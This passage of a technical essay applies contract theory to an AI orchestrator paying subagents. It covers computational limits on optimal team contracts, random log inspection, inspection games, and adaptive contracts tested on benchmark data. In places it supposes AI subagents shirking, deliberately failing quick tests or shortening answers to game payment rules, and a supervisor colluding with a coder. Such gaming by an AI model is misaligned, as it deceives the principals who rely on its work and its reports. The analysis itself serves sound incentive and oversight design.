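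Redundant subagents add nothing, so no bonus could make them work, and the orchestrator can ignore any team that contains them. In a team without redundancy, each subagent's contribution is fixed, as in the additive case. The algorithm then finds the most value it can get for each of a range of bonus totals. With this method, Feldman and colleagues get an efficient approximation scheme for all matroid rank functions and a fully polynomial one when the limits apply to separate groups. They also prove that no fully polynomial scheme exists for matroids in general.

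Suppose instead that the orchestrator assigns each subagent to one job, and a team's value is that of the best assignment. This kind of reward function is called OXS. Taking one coder off the team may lead the orchestrator to move a second coder to the first one's job and a third to the second's, so each subagent's contribution depends on the whole assignment. Feldman and colleagues prove that computing the best contract for OXS rewards has no approximation scheme unless P = NP. The result also applies to gross substitutes, the larger class of functions for which a greedy procedure answers every demand query exactly.

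This result matters less in practice than it may seem. The proof translates a hard problem about networks into a contract, and all the teams that correspond to solutions of the network problem leave the orchestrator with a payoff between about 0.995 and 0.996. Picking the wrong one lowers that payoff by less than 0.1%. The proof shows that fast algorithms can't avoid some small error, but the known algorithms guarantee only 43% of the best payoff. The best guarantee a fast algorithm can achieve could lie anywhere between 43% and just under 100%.

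### Where the guarantees run out

A subagent's contribution can also grow when others join, even if the subagents are not strictly complements. For example, suppose the orchestrator can follow any of several plans, each subagent adds a fixed amount under each plan, and the orchestrator uses whichever plan gives the highest total. The function that gives each team's total is called XOS. *Multi-Agent Contracts* guarantees a constant fraction of the best payoff for XOS functions, but only with demand queries. With value queries, no algorithm can guarantee more than a fraction 4/n^(1/6) of the best payoff for n subagents, though this bound rules nothing out below 4,096 subagents.

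The class of subadditive functions is broader, requiring only that two groups together never achieve more than the sum of what each achieves alone. Hiring the best single subagent guarantees 1/*n* of the best payoff. The paper proves that no algorithm can guarantee more than about 20/√*n* of it, even with demand queries, but this limit only matters above 400 subagents, where 20/√*n* falls below 1.

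Ultra functions allow some complementarity. With an ultra function, any member of one team can swap places with some member of another team that is at least as large, without lowering the sum of the two teams' chances of success. For example, the chance of success can depend only on how many subagents work and jump once enough of them do. Feldman and colleagues prove that the best contract can be hard to compute for a team with an ultra function, although it is easy to compute for a single agent that chooses among many actions. Their hard cases contain one hidden set of half the subagents that is slightly less successful than other sets of its size. The orchestrator can profit only from teams made up of this set and one more subagent. A value query reveals the set only if it tests exactly that set, and with a hundred subagents there are about 10²⁹ candidates. Any fast algorithm therefore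 gets an exponentially small fraction of the best payoff on average. However, the best payoff in that example is only about 0.00014, so an orchestrator that paid nobody would lose almost nothing.

For full complements, *On Supermodular Contracts and Dense Subgraphs* proves that getting within any finite factor of the best payoff is NP-hard. An algorithm with such a guarantee would have to find a profitable team whenever one existed, and that alone is NP-hard. An additive guarantee, which allows a fixed loss instead of a percentage loss, is easier to meet when the best payoff is tiny. The paper gives an algorithm with an additive guarantee for projects whose value comes from pairs of subagents working together.

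### Stages in series and in parallel

The best contract for a pipeline like the billing repair, in which every stage must succeed, is easy to compute when the stages are independent, because independence gives the problem a special structure. These results look discouraging for the billing repair because such a pipeline is a case of full complements.

Suppose stage *i* succeeds with probability aᵢ if its subagent is careless and bᵢ if it is careful. When a careful member of team S shirks, the pipeline's chance of success falls from f(S) to f(S) × aᵢ/bᵢ. Its marginal contribution is therefore f(S)(1 − aᵢ/bᵢ), and its expected payment is

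f(S) × cᵢ / fᵢ(S) = cᵢ / (1 − aᵢ/bᵢ).

The charge for each careful subagent is fixed, because the rest of the team cancels out. For the billing repair, it is the 0.225 per stage found earlier. The orchestrator only has to maximise the chance of success minus these charges. This is a demand query, and there are fast exact methods for answering one when the subagents are complements.

If the stages are also identical, each additional careful subagent raises the chance of success by more than the one before, so the orchestrator should pay everyone or no one. With ten stages like those of the billing repair, it should pay everyone only if a success is worth more than about 6.5, although careful work by all ten would add more value than it costs once a success is worth more than about 2.9.

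A fast exact algorithm exists for computing the best contract when agents work in series. Emek and Feldman (2009), in *Computing Optimal Contracts in Series-Parallel Heterogeneous Combinatorial Agencies*, proved that the problem is NP-hard when agents work in parallel and one success is enough, and gave a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme for it. Many pipelines mix the two structures, for example when two coders work from one searcher's notes. For these mixtures, Emek and Feldman gave a scheme that gets as close to the optimum as desired on all but a small fraction of cases and reports failure on the rest.

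The best contract is harder to compute when the subagents' work combines in more complicated ways. Babaioff and colleagues studied networks in which each subagent controls one link and the project succeeds if some working path connects the two ends. Computing the chance of success is a known hard counting problem even when every subagent works, and they showed that an algorithm for the best contract could be used to solve it. An orchestrator could still estimate that chance by simulating the network many times, so the difficulty is again in getting an exact answer.

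All of this requires the stages to fail independently. If a careful coder can notice that the searcher misread the documentation, the coder's effort matters more when the searcher shirks. The expected payments then depend on the team, so the fixed charges no longer apply.

| How efforts combine | Best known algorithm | Known barrier |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Independent stages in series | Exact and fast | None |
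| Independent alternatives in parallel | Fully polynomial scheme | Exact answer is NP-hard |
| Additive | Fully polynomial scheme | Exact answer is NP-hard |
| Matroid rank, a limit for each group | Fully polynomial scheme | Exact answer is NP-hard |
| Matroid rank, general | Efficient scheme | No fully polynomial scheme |
| OXS and gross substitutes | Factor 2.311 | No approximation scheme |
| Submodular (all substitutes) | Factor 2.311 | No factor below about 1.43 with value queries, or 1.03 with both kinds |
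| XOS | Constant factor with both kinds of query; factor *n* with value queries | No approximation scheme with both kinds; no constant factor with value queries |
| Subadditive | Factor *n* | No factor below about √n/20 |
| Ultra | No useful guarantee | Every factor below exponential ruled out |
| Supermodular (full complements) | Additive scheme if value comes from pairs | No finite factor |

### Subagents that become available one at a time

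An orchestrator may have to make offers before it knows which subagents will be available. *Online Multi-Agent Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) studies subagents that come up in a known order, each available with a known probability. The orchestrator must set each one's share as soon as it comes up. The paper compares the orchestrator's payoff with what it would get if it knew from the start which subagents would be available.

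For substitutes, the square-root prices again get within a constant factor of the best contract. The orchestrator hires a subagent if its contribution to the team hired so far exceeds its price, and stops before the team's chance of success passes a set level. The orchestrator cannot drop anyone later, so it pays each subagent twice the share needed to motivate that subagent when hired. Some may still shirk because later hires make them less useful. But a subagent with a doubled share shirks only if its contribution has fallen by more than half, so the shirkers account for at most half of the team's reward.

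This works if the subagents decide how hard to work after all the offers have been made. If each one must decide immediately, no policy gets within a constant factor. The proven gap grows as log n / (log log n)² for n subagents, which is about 2 for teams of a hundred to a million, ignoring constants. With XOS rewards, no policy gets within a constant factor even when the subagents can wait.

### Subagents whose costs are private

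The algorithms above all take the costs as known, but another firm's agent may know its own cost and ability better than the orchestrator does. Bollini, Castiglioni and Marchesi (2026), in *Matching Tasks to Agents*, solve the case of one task and several candidates, assuming that a careless agent never succeeds. An agent's incentives then depend only on its cost divided by its chance of success, which is the smallest bonus for which it will work. Each agent reports its cost and ability, and the orchestrator gives the task to the agent with the highest expected profit, adjusted for the extra pay needed to keep reports honest.

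Suppose two coders each succeed with probability 0.9 when careful, and each has a cost of 0.1 or 0.3 with equal probability. The smallest bonuses that induce careful work are 0.111 and 0.333, respectively. The orchestrator gives the job to a low-cost coder if there is one, and to the first coder in a tie. It offers the winner the highest bonus that coder could have asked for and still won. A low-cost first coder facing a high-cost rival is therefore offered 0.333 and gains nothing by lying. The orchestrator keeps 0.7 on average, compared with 0.75 if it knew the costs and 0.6 if it always offered the first coder 0.333.

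The loss can be much larger in bad cases. With N agents and K possible types each, the orchestrator may get only about 1/(NK) of what it would earn if it knew the types. With several tasks, a best contract may not exist, because the orchestrator can keep improving its payoff by making some assignments rarer and their bonuses larger. Bollini and colleagues show how to get as close as desired to the limit of that payoff when the number of agents is small and fixed.

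### Ten subagents or several hundred

Ten subagents can form 1,024 teams, and a computer can work out the payoff of every one in well under a second. Thirty can form only about a billion. At this size the orchestrator can pick the best team by checking them all, so worst-case hardness is irrelevant.

Finding each team's success rate is harder than comparing the teams. The theory treats a value query as a single exact step, but an orchestrator has to estimate f(S) by running the pipeline. Measuring a success rate near one half to within a standard error of 0.01 takes about 2,500 runs, so measuring all 1,024 teams would take about 2.6 million. The orchestrator would also have to ensure that the right subagents worked carefully in each run, which is difficult with another firm's agents. If the stages are independent, ten stages require only twenty numbers, the success rates of each stage with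 and without careful work. A good model of how the stages combine therefore saves more work than a better algorithm.

With several hundred different subagents, trying every team is impossible, so the approximation results become useful. But large teams of AI subagents often consist of many copies of a few models with a few instructions. Copies doing the same job are interchangeable, so the orchestrator only has to decide how many of each kind to pay. With ninety subagents, thirty of each of three kinds, there are only 31³ = 29,791 teams to compare.

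An orchestrator that rewards its own subagents with points has a simpler problem, however many subagents it has. Points cost it nothing, so the best team is the one that maximizes the chance of success minus the cost of tokens. A single demand query, with token costs as prices, finds this team.

The problem becomes hard again, even for small teams, when each subagent has many choices. If each of ten subagents can take or skip ten steps, such as reading a changelog or running a particular test, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, as many as for a hundred subagents that only work or shirk. A subagent paid a share α picks the steps that maximise α times the chance of success minus their cost. Finding those steps is a demand query with each cost divided by α. If the steps are gross substitutes, the orchestrator can find every share at which the subagent switches to a different set of steps and choose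 the best share. For submodular rewards in general, *On the (In)approximability of Combinatorial Contracts* proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm using value queries can guarantee a constant-factor approximation, even for one such subagent.

When several subagents can each take many steps, an algorithm that uses demand queries can still approximate the best contract to within a constant factor for submodular rewards. A cap on total payments worsens this guarantee by at most a constant factor if each subagent only chooses whether to work or shirk. If each can take many steps, *One Action Too Many*, by Feldman, Gal-Tzur and colleagues, proves a strong impossibility result for submodular rewards under a cap, but still gives a constant-factor approximation for gross substitutes and a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme for additive rewards.

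## Inspecting only some of the work

An orchestrator that lacks the resources to inspect every repair closely can inspect a random sample. The chance of inspection influences the coder even on repairs that nobody inspects, so a few inspections can replace part of the bonus.

### Reading the coder's log at random

Suppose the orchestrator still pays a bonus *b* for a successful repair, but with probability *q* it also reads the coder's log. Reading it costs the orchestrator *d* and shows whether the coder worked carefully. If the coder did not, it gets nothing. A careless coder then collects the bonus only when the repair succeeds and no inspection takes place, so it expects 0.5b(1 − q). Careful work is worthwhile if

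0.9b − 0.1 ≥ 0.5b(1 − q), that is, b ≥ 0.1 / (0.4 + 0.5q).

Without inspections, this gives the familiar 0.25. If the orchestrator inspects every repair, 0.111 is enough, which on average just covers the coder's cost, leaving no rent.

The orchestrator's total cost is 0.9b + qd. Inspecting more often allows a smaller bonus, but each added inspection saves less than the one before. The first few save about 0.28 each in bonus payments, and the last few, when the orchestrator already reads nearly every log, save about 0.056 each. So the orchestrator should never inspect if an inspection costs more than 0.28 and always inspect if one costs less than 0.056. Between those costs, the best inspection rate is q = 2(√(0.045/d) − 0.4).

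| Cost of an inspection | Best inspection rate | Bonus | Expected payment | Expected cost of inspecting | Total |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 0.05 | 100% | 0.111 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.150 |
| 0.1 | 54% | 0.149 | 0.134 | 0.054 | 0.188 |
| 0.2 | 15% | 0.211 | 0.190 | 0.030 | 0.219 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 0.250 | 0.225 | 0 | 0.225 |

If each inspection costs 0.1, inspecting 54% of repairs costs less than inspecting none (0.225) or all of them (0.2). The orchestrator can save a little more by waiting for the outcome and reading the log only when the repair succeeds, since it pays nothing for failures. It would then inspect 61% of the successes and spend 0.183.

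Most of the orchestrator's gain comes out of the coder's rent, which falls from 0.125 to 0.034. The money spent on inspections benefits neither side, so together they are worse off by 0.054. Inspection creates value only when it makes careful work worth paying for. The orchestrator pays for careful work if a success is worth more than about 0.56 without inspection, or about 0.47 with it.

Real inspections also miss some careless work. If reading the log exposes it only half the time, the orchestrator needs twice as many inspections for the same effect, which is equivalent to each inspection costing twice as much. At 0.1 per inspection, it would read 30% of the logs and spend 0.219, barely less than it would without inspecting.

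### Very rare inspections with very large payments

So far the orchestrator has used inspections only to withhold a bonus. In theory, it could do much better by paying only when it inspects. Suppose it reads 1% of the logs, pays 10 whenever a log it reads shows careful work, and pays nothing otherwise. A careful coder expects 0.1, which covers its cost of effort, and a careless one gets nothing. The inspections cost 0.001 per repair on average, so the orchestrator spends 0.101 in total and keeps 0.799, almost the first best of 0.8. If it reads one log in 10,000 and pays 1,000, it gets even closer. *Contracts with Inspections* (Ezra, Leonardi and Russo, 2024) gives the general version, in which the payment is the cost of effort divided by the probability of inspection.

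Saig and colleagues, in their work on adaptive contracts, prove that an orchestrator that can promise payments of any size can always lower the cost of a contract with random inspection. Halving the inspection rate and doubling the payments that follow an inspection halves the cost of inspecting and leaves the subagent's average pay unchanged for every action. Repeating this change produces ever more extreme contracts whose inspection costs approach zero, so no best contract exists.

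Such contracts are impractical. Few buyers can pay 1,000 for a repair worth 1, and a coder that did 10,000 careful repairs would still have a 37% chance of earning nothing. Milder versions are more reasonable for a large seller. With 1% inspections and payments of 10, the same 10,000 repairs would earn about 1,000, give or take 100. But a small seller that dislikes risk would want extra pay to accept even this, and the orchestrator has a strong motive to cheat, because skipping an inspection saves it a payment of 10 as well as the cost of reading the log.

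*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tests a payment rule that, much like the lottery, divides each audited agent's payment by the audit probability. The experiment held the agents' reports fixed and replayed the payments at audit rates from 5% to 100%. As audits became rarer, the variance of payments and the size of the largest ones rose sharply. Rounds with no audit, which give the buyer no information, were common at low rates and nearly disappeared at about 70%.

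A buyer that sends one seller many jobs can inspect rarely without such large payments. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes random audits of a company that serves a language model. It shows that the number of audits needed depends on how often the company cheats and how sure the auditor wants to be, not on how many requests the company handles. If the company cheats on a tenth of requests, and an audit detects cheating on only 1% of those requests and never flags an honest answer, about 3,000 audits give a 95% chance of catching the company. A large service may handle billions of requests in a day, so 3,000 is a tiny share. Far fewer inspections are needed if the log always reveals shirking. If the coder shirks on a tenth of its repairs, 29 inspections give the same chance of catching it, whether it did a thousand repairs or a million. Rare inspection deters shirking only if one discovery costs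 the seller far more than one bonus, for example because the buyer stops sending it work.

An orchestrator that rewards its subagents with points can promise 1,000 points if a rare inspection finds careful work, or deduct 1,000 if it finds careless work. Either keeps the effort spent on inspections low, as long as the subagent properly weighs a small chance of a large reward or penalty.

### Why the orchestrator has to commit itself

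These calculations assume that the orchestrator inspects at the rate it announced. Suppose instead that it decides whether to read the log after the coder has finished but before it knows whether the repair works. If it believes that the coder worked carefully, an inspection costs 0.1 and saves nothing, so it prefers not to inspect. Under the contract with a bonus of 0.149, it would not inspect even if it were certain that the coder had shirked, because withholding the bonus would save only 0.5 × 0.149, or about 0.075, on average, which is less than the inspection costs. The coder can predict this, so it shirks. The orchestrator then keeps 0.425, less than the 0.5 it would keep by offering no bonus.

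Economists call this situation an inspection game. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains that in the game's usual form, neither side can settle on one choice. If the inspector always inspects, the other side complies and inspecting is a waste, but if the inspector never inspects, the other side violates the rules and inspecting becomes worthwhile. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random, so some violations always occur.

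The coder's repair fits this pattern when inspections are cheaper. Suppose reading a log costs 0.02 and the bonus is 0.2. The coder is indifferent between working and shirking if the orchestrator inspects 20% of repairs. The orchestrator is indifferent between inspecting and not if the coder shirks 20% of the time, since an inspection then saves 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.02. In this equilibrium the orchestrator keeps 0.656. If it committed to inspecting 20% of repairs, the coder would always work and the orchestrator would keep 0.716. Without commitment, the orchestrator's best bonus is about 0.133, which leaves it with 0.676, almost the same as a bonus of 0.25 and no inspections. It could keep 0.78 by committing to inspect every repair.

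In equilibrium, harsher penalties reduce how often the orchestrator inspects, but not how often the coder shirks. Suppose that a coder caught shirking also loses future business worth 0.1 to it. The orchestrator now needs to inspect only 10% of repairs to keep the coder indifferent, but the coder still shirks 20% of the time, because that rate keeps the orchestrator indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which applies such games to an AI solver and an AI auditor, describes this as a known "paradox of penalties". It also cites laboratory experiments with people in which higher penalties led to fewer inspections, as the theory predicts, but offenders responded to the penalties more than the equilibrium predicts. Penalties may therefore deter more in practice than in the model.

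*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) studies an inspector with a limited number of inspections to spread over many periods, like an orchestrator with a fixed inspection budget for a long job. If the inspector can commit to its random schedule, the other side complies as long as any inspections remain, and the inspector is better off than without commitment.

Software can make this kind of commitment more easily than a manager can. A developer can put the random draw in the ordinary code that runs the orchestrator, so the model never decides whether an inspection is worthwhile. A coder from another firm would still need a reason to believe that the code works as described. The orchestrator can also assign inspections to a separate supervisor and reward it for doing them, but *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* points out that the supervisor and the coder may then collude.

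### Paying for a better evaluation after a first look

The buyer of another firm's work usually cannot read a log of how it was done, but it can choose how closely to examine the result. In what Saig and colleagues call adaptive contracts, the principal gets a free but rough signal, such as whether a short test suite passed, and uses it to decide whether to buy a better evaluation.

The principal announces three things in advance:

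- for each possible signal, whether it will inspect,
- the payment for each signal that it does not inspect,
- the payment for each combination of signal and evaluation result when it does inspect.

The agent then chooses an action, which here is usually a model, and the principal tries to minimize the sum of expected payments and inspection costs.

The quick tests from earlier, which pass 90% of good repairs and 20% of bad ones, can serve as the rough signal. Paying on the tests alone costs about 0.296. Suppose a full review costs *d* and shows for certain whether the repair works. If the orchestrator reviews every repair that passes the quick tests and pays only for those that work, a bonus of 0.278 is enough. It then spends 0.225 on payments and 0.83*d* on reviews, which is cheaper than paying on the tests alone if a review costs less than about 0.086.

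The formally cheapest contract has the orchestrator review only the repairs that *fail* the quick tests and pay 2.5 for each one that turns out to work. The coder's average pay is again 0.225, but the orchestrator now reviews only 17% of repairs. This is a mild form of the lottery, with a rare signal in place of a rare inspection. A careful coder could exploit it by making its good repairs fail the quick tests on purpose, which would raise its average pay to 2.25.

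Inspection can also cost as much as the net value of the work. Saig and colleagues give an example with a cheap model that costs the provider 0 and produces nothing of value, and a good model that costs it 1 and produces a value of 2. The signal the buyer sees for free is the same for both models, and an evaluation that costs 1 reveals which one the provider used. To get the good model, the buyer has to pay 1 for the evaluation and 1 to the provider, which leaves the buyer nothing, although the good model creates a net value of 1 before the evaluation. In ordinary contract problems, paying the provider a share of the value always secures the buyer part of the first best, but that guarantee fails here because the buyer cannot observe the value for free.

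An orchestrator is in a similar position if the only free evidence is the coder's own statement that the repair works. It would have to check every repair before paying, at a total cost of 0.225 + d, where d is the cost of a check. Effort adds 0.4 to the expected value, so it is worth paying for only if d is less than 0.175.

### When the best adaptive contract is easy to find

For any fixed choice of signals to inspect, a linear program gives the cheapest payments, as in the basic model. The difficulty is that 20 possible signals allow about a million such choices.

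Saig and colleagues identify two situations in which the search is short. In the first, the agent has only a few actions. With *n* actions, a cheapest contract never needs more than *n* − 1 positive payments. If every result of an inspection leads to a payment of zero, the principal can skip the inspection and pay zero for that signal. So the principal never has to inspect more than *n* − 1 signals. If the agent is a provider with four models and there are 20 possible signals, the principal has to try only 1,351 plans.

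In the other situation, the inspection result is independent of the free signal once the model is known, as when the buyer tests a fresh random batch of tasks. Better results are also relatively more likely from a costlier model. If the buyer wants the costliest model, there is at least one optimal contract in which the buyer inspects at most one signal and makes at most two kinds of payment, one for the highest signal that is not inspected and one for the highest inspection result.

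Without such structure, even getting within a constant factor of the best payoff is NP-hard. The proof uses a problem about graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. The problem is to find the largest independent set, meaning the largest group of points with no lines between them, and even finding one of roughly that size is known to be hard.

Suppose a coder's job involves many files, and each possible shortcut spoils exactly two of them. Shortcuts take no effort and careful work takes almost none. The orchestrator sees one file at random and must decide in advance which files it would read closely if they came up. Reading a file exposes any shortcut that spoiled it. Careful work is the coder's best choice only if, for every shortcut, the orchestrator would read at least one of the two spoiled files. If each file is a point and each shortcut is a line joining the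 two files it spoils, the files the orchestrator can leave unread form an independent set, meaning that no line joins any two of them.

In the proof, each file the orchestrator is ready to read costs it 1 on average, and the job is worth about 1 per file. The orchestrator therefore keeps about 1 for each file it can leave unread. Suppose there are three files, A, B and C, and one shortcut spoils A and B while another spoils B and C. The orchestrator then needs to read only B, and it keeps about 2. With thousands of files, a fast algorithm that always secured a constant fraction of the best payoff would also find large independent sets.

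This difficulty arises only when a subagent can cut corners in very many ways, each visible only in certain places. Long coding jobs may well allow this, but a provider choosing among a handful of models has only a few ways to cut corners.

### Random inspection of results

Saig and colleagues also study two restrictions that rule out the lottery but still allow random inspection. In the first, the buyer announces payments but cannot commit to an inspection rate. The provider then believes the buyer will inspect at random only if the buyer is equally well off either way, so the payment without an inspection must equal the cost of the inspection plus the average payment after it. In the second, an inspection can lower the payment but never raise it, which fits a review that looks for hidden bugs.

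Either restriction guarantees that a best contract exists. Random inspection then never costs the buyer more than a fixed plan, and sometimes costs less. In their example, the provider can choose among three actions, the buyer wants the one that costs 1, and each inspection costs 1.

| Rule | Inspection probability | Buyer's expected cost |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Always inspect after the better signal | 100% | 6.6 |
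| Committed rate, inspection can only lower pay | 62.5% | 6.375 |
| No committed rate, inspection can raise pay | 52.5% | 6.315 |
| Committed rate, any payments | Approaches 0 | Approaches 6 |

The realistic rules save only 3% to 4%. Surprisingly, a buyer that cannot commit does better here than one that can commit but cannot reward a good inspection result.

The buyer that cannot commit to inspecting can still get reliably good work, unlike the orchestrator that read the coder's log. An honest coder's log always shows that the coder earned the bonus, so the orchestrator cannot save money by reading it. When the buyer evaluates the result, it sometimes finds faults in careful work and pays less, so it has a reason to inspect even a provider it trusts.

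Approximating the best contract remains NP-hard for a buyer who cannot commit in advance, whether or not inspections can raise the payment. Saig and colleagues leave open how hard the problem is for a buyer who can commit but whose inspections can only lower the payment.

### Two case studies with language models

Saig and colleagues computed adaptive contracts from published benchmark results to see how much such contracts might save. In the first study, a buyer wants good answers to questions, and the provider can use GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini or GPT-4o. The data come from AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares models' answers to 805 prompts with those of a reference model, GPT-4 Turbo. The buyer can see for free whether an answer has at least 250 characters, and can pay $0.30 to have a person compare it with the reference. An answer that wins the comparison is worth $2 to the buyer.

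Under the best contract, the buyer inspects only short answers, paying $0.47 for each one that wins and $0.03 for any long answer. The provider then does best by using GPT-4o, and the buyer keeps $1.00 per answer on average, 14% more than under the best non-adaptive contract. Only 11% of GPT-4o's answers are short, so inspections cost an average of about $0.03 per answer, compared with $0.30 if the buyer inspected everything.

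Both sides gain from inspections in this example. Using GPT-4o costs the provider less than half a cent per answer, but the buyer pays about five cents because an answer's length and an occasional comparison are weak evidence of which model wrote it. Without inspections, the buyer would do better to accept GPT-4o mini, the cheapest of the three models, and the provider would earn almost nothing.

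The result depends on the assumed prices and on the prompts. The adaptive contract kept its advantage when inspections cost anywhere from a fifth to five times the assumed price, and the advantage was largest when a winning answer was worth about $3. In 100 random redraws of the prompts, the adaptive contract was strictly better about 90% of the time, with gains mostly between 1.5% and 21%.

A more serious weakness is that a provider can control the length of its answers. The provider earns about $0.22 on average for a short answer from GPT-4o and $0.03 for a long one. If it instructed GPT-4o to keep every answer short, and these answers still won as often as the model's short answers do now, it would earn more than four times as much. The buyer would pay for a comparison every time and keep about $0.40 instead of $1.00. Saig and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They consider human judgment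 and unit tests much harder to game, but in this contract answer length, which is easy to game, determines when a human judges the answers.

The second study uses six OpenAI models as coding agents on 500 reports from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports that come with tests. The models fixed between 26% and 65% of the bugs. The buyer always wants the best model, GPT-5, but the provider is most tempted to use GPT-5 mini instead, which fixed 59.8% at about an eighth of the cost. In the basic version, the buyer first runs two tests and can then pay for eight more.

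The buyer should run the extra tests after two passes when inspections are cheap, after two failures when they cost more, and not at all when they are very expensive. GPT-5 would pass both tests 42% of the time and fail both only 12% of the time, so inspecting after failures requires far fewer inspections. At one assumed price per test, the best of the designs the team compared had three initial tests and an extended suite of 17. The contracts kept their simple form, with at most one inspected signal, when the team made test results depend on one another or added random noise to the success rates.

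The simple form creates another lottery, because any payment that depends on the extended suite goes only to a perfect score. At a success rate of 65%, GPT-5 would pass all 17 tests about once in 1,500 attempts, so the payment would have to be correspondingly large. A limit on payments would change the design. Letting the buyer choose which model to aim for would also change it, since many buyers would accept a 59.8% success rate at an eighth of the cost.

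Both studies are calculations from benchmark scores, and no provider was ever offered one of these contracts. The AlpacaEval models date from November 2023 to July 2024 and the SWE-bench models from April to August 2025, so their prices and success rates no longer describe the choice a buyer faces in late 2026. The method still applies to newer models, but the 14% figure would have to be recalculated for them.

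### Inspecting the action itself

Ezra and colleagues analyze inspections that reveal what the agent did, extending the example of the coder's log to many actions. The principal suggests an action, promises a payment for success, and commits to a random choice of which actions to inspect. Inspecting an action shows whether the agent took it. If the agent took a different action from the one suggested, and the principal inspects either of the two, the agent gets nothing. An inspection can never increase the agent's pay, which rules out the lottery.

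For another firm's agent, the nearest equivalent to reading the log is an audit of which model produced the answer.

In one of their examples, the agent can do nothing, work moderately or work carefully. These cost the agent 0, 0.1 and 0.35, and the project succeeds with probability 0.1, 0.5 and 1, respectively. Checking whether the agent worked carefully costs the principal 0.1, and checking for either of the other actions costs 1.

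| Inspection of careful work | Payment for success | Principal keeps |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Never | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| One time in three | 0.375 | 0.592 |

The random scheme in the 2024 version of the paper, with a payment of 0.35 and an inspection rate of 3/7, does not work. It would leave the principal 0.607, slightly more than the scheme in the last row, but the agent would earn 0.35 × 0.1 × 4/7 = 0.02 by doing nothing and exactly zero, after costs, by working carefully. The last row uses corrected figures, and random inspection still beats both fixed policies.

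The advantage of random inspection can grow in proportion to the number of actions. Ezra and colleagues construct cases with *n* actions in which one inspection costs as much as the whole project could earn. A principal that always inspects therefore keeps nothing, and one that never inspects must give nearly all the value to the agent. A principal that inspects half the time keeps half of the first best, which is at least n/4 times what it would keep under any fixed policy. The amounts are tiny, however, and with 20 actions this principal keeps only about 0.00001 of the value of a success. On the billing repair, random inspection raises the orchestrator's payoff only from 0.7 to 0.712 when an inspection costs 0.1.

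The best fixed policy is easy to find, even when there are many actions and the cost of inspecting several together is complicated. For each action the principal might suggest, one option is to inspect that action and pay just enough to cover its cost. Otherwise, the payment should be either that same amount or an amount at which the agent would be indifferent between the suggested action and another. For each of these payments, the principal must inspect exactly those actions that the agent would still prefer to the suggested one. With *n* actions, this leaves roughly *n*² policies to compare.

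Random policies are harder, because the principal has to choose a probability for every set of actions it might inspect together. Ezra and colleagues solve this efficiently when inspection costs are submodular, meaning that an additional check costs no more when the principal is already making others. This can happen when checks use the same log.

Only the overall chance of inspecting each action affects the agent, so the principal can produce those chances in whatever way is cheapest. With submodular costs, that means bundling the checks. If the principal needs to check for skipped tests 20% of the time and for unread files 50% of the time, it should check for both 20% of the time and for unread files alone another 30%. With *n* actions, the principal then never needs more than *n* + 1 different sets of checks. The algorithm divides the possible payments into ranges within which the order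 of the required chances stays the same, and solves a problem with two unknowns in each range.

For the broader class of XOS inspection costs, finding the exact best random policy takes a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of actions. In the hard cases used in the proof, one hidden family of sets of actions is slightly cheaper to inspect than others of similar size. As with several of the hardness results for teams, missing it loses very little money. The principal keeps about 0.88 in these cases, and a principal who ignored the hidden family and inspected all of those actions together would lose less than 0.005 divided by the number of actions. *Contract Design Beyond Hidden-Actions* (Ezra, Leonardi and Russo, 2026) also shows that no approximation scheme exists for subadditive costs, the next broader class, so some loss is unavoidable there for a fast algorithm.

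When inspection is random, the principal can sometimes gain by suggesting an action it does not want. In an example from the 2024 version, the best scheme with an honest suggestion leaves the principal about 0.355. The principal keeps 0.425 if it instead tells the agent to do nothing and promises it the full value of a success. The agent still does best by working carefully, even though the principal will catch it disobeying half the time and withhold the payment. Real subagents might not respond well to such an instruction, and a seller would be unlikely to accept a contract that punished it for doing the job.

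## Checking each stage and using subagents as checkers

When one subagent does a job alone, the orchestrator only has to decide how often and how closely to check its work. In a pipeline, it also has to decide which stages to check, and it can use some subagents to check the others.

### Paying each subagent for its own stage

In the two-stage pipeline, the searcher and the coder each needed a bonus of 0.278 for a working repair, and both might still shirk. If the orchestrator can judge each subagent's output separately at no cost, a bonus of 0.25 is enough for each, as it was for a coder working alone. Expected pay is 2 × 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.45, and the orchestrator keeps 0.81 − 0.45 = 0.36, the same as before. But each subagent's bonus no longer depends on its partner's work, so with a bonus just above 0.25, careful work is its best choice whatever its partner does, and the two no longer risk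 settling into mutual shirking.

The orchestrator can also stop when the searcher's notes fail, which happens one time in ten. The coder's expected pay then falls from 0.225 to 0.2025.

| | Expected pay | Orchestrator keeps | Mutual shirking possible |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Bonuses for the final result | 0.45 | 0.36 | Yes |
| Bonuses for each stage | 0.45 | 0.36 | No |
| Bonuses for each stage, stopping after a failure | 0.4275 | 0.3825 | No |

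If the orchestrator trusts the subagents to settle on careful work without checks, the checks gain it only 0.0225, so it should not spend more than that on them. If it insists on a guarantee of careful work, its best option without checks is to pay nobody and keep 0.25, so the checks are worth up to 0.1325.

The orchestrator can also hire a fresh subagent whenever a stage fails its check. Suppose it pays a flat fee of 0.1 per attempt, plus any bonus. A careless subagent needs two attempts on average, so each stage costs 0.2. Careful subagents need fewer attempts, but with their bonuses each stage costs about 0.36. The orchestrator should then skip the bonuses and hire careless subagents until one passes. This depends on the attempts failing independently and on the check being reliable.

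The precedent for paying by stage comes from computer networks. *Hidden-Action in Multi-Hop Routing* (Feldman, Chuang and colleagues, 2005) studies a packet of data that passes through *n* routers in turn. Forwarding the packet costs a router *c*, dropping it costs nothing, and each link loses it with probability *k* even if every router forwards it. If the sender sees only whether the packet arrives, its best contract pays router *i* an amount c/(1 − k)^(n−i+1) on arrival and nothing otherwise. If the sender can see each hop, it can pay every router c/(1 − k) when the packet reaches the next one. The paper proves that the sender's expected payoff is the same in both cases. However, monitoring each hop makes forwarding a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best for a router whatever the others do, whereas without monitoring it is only a Nash equilibrium.

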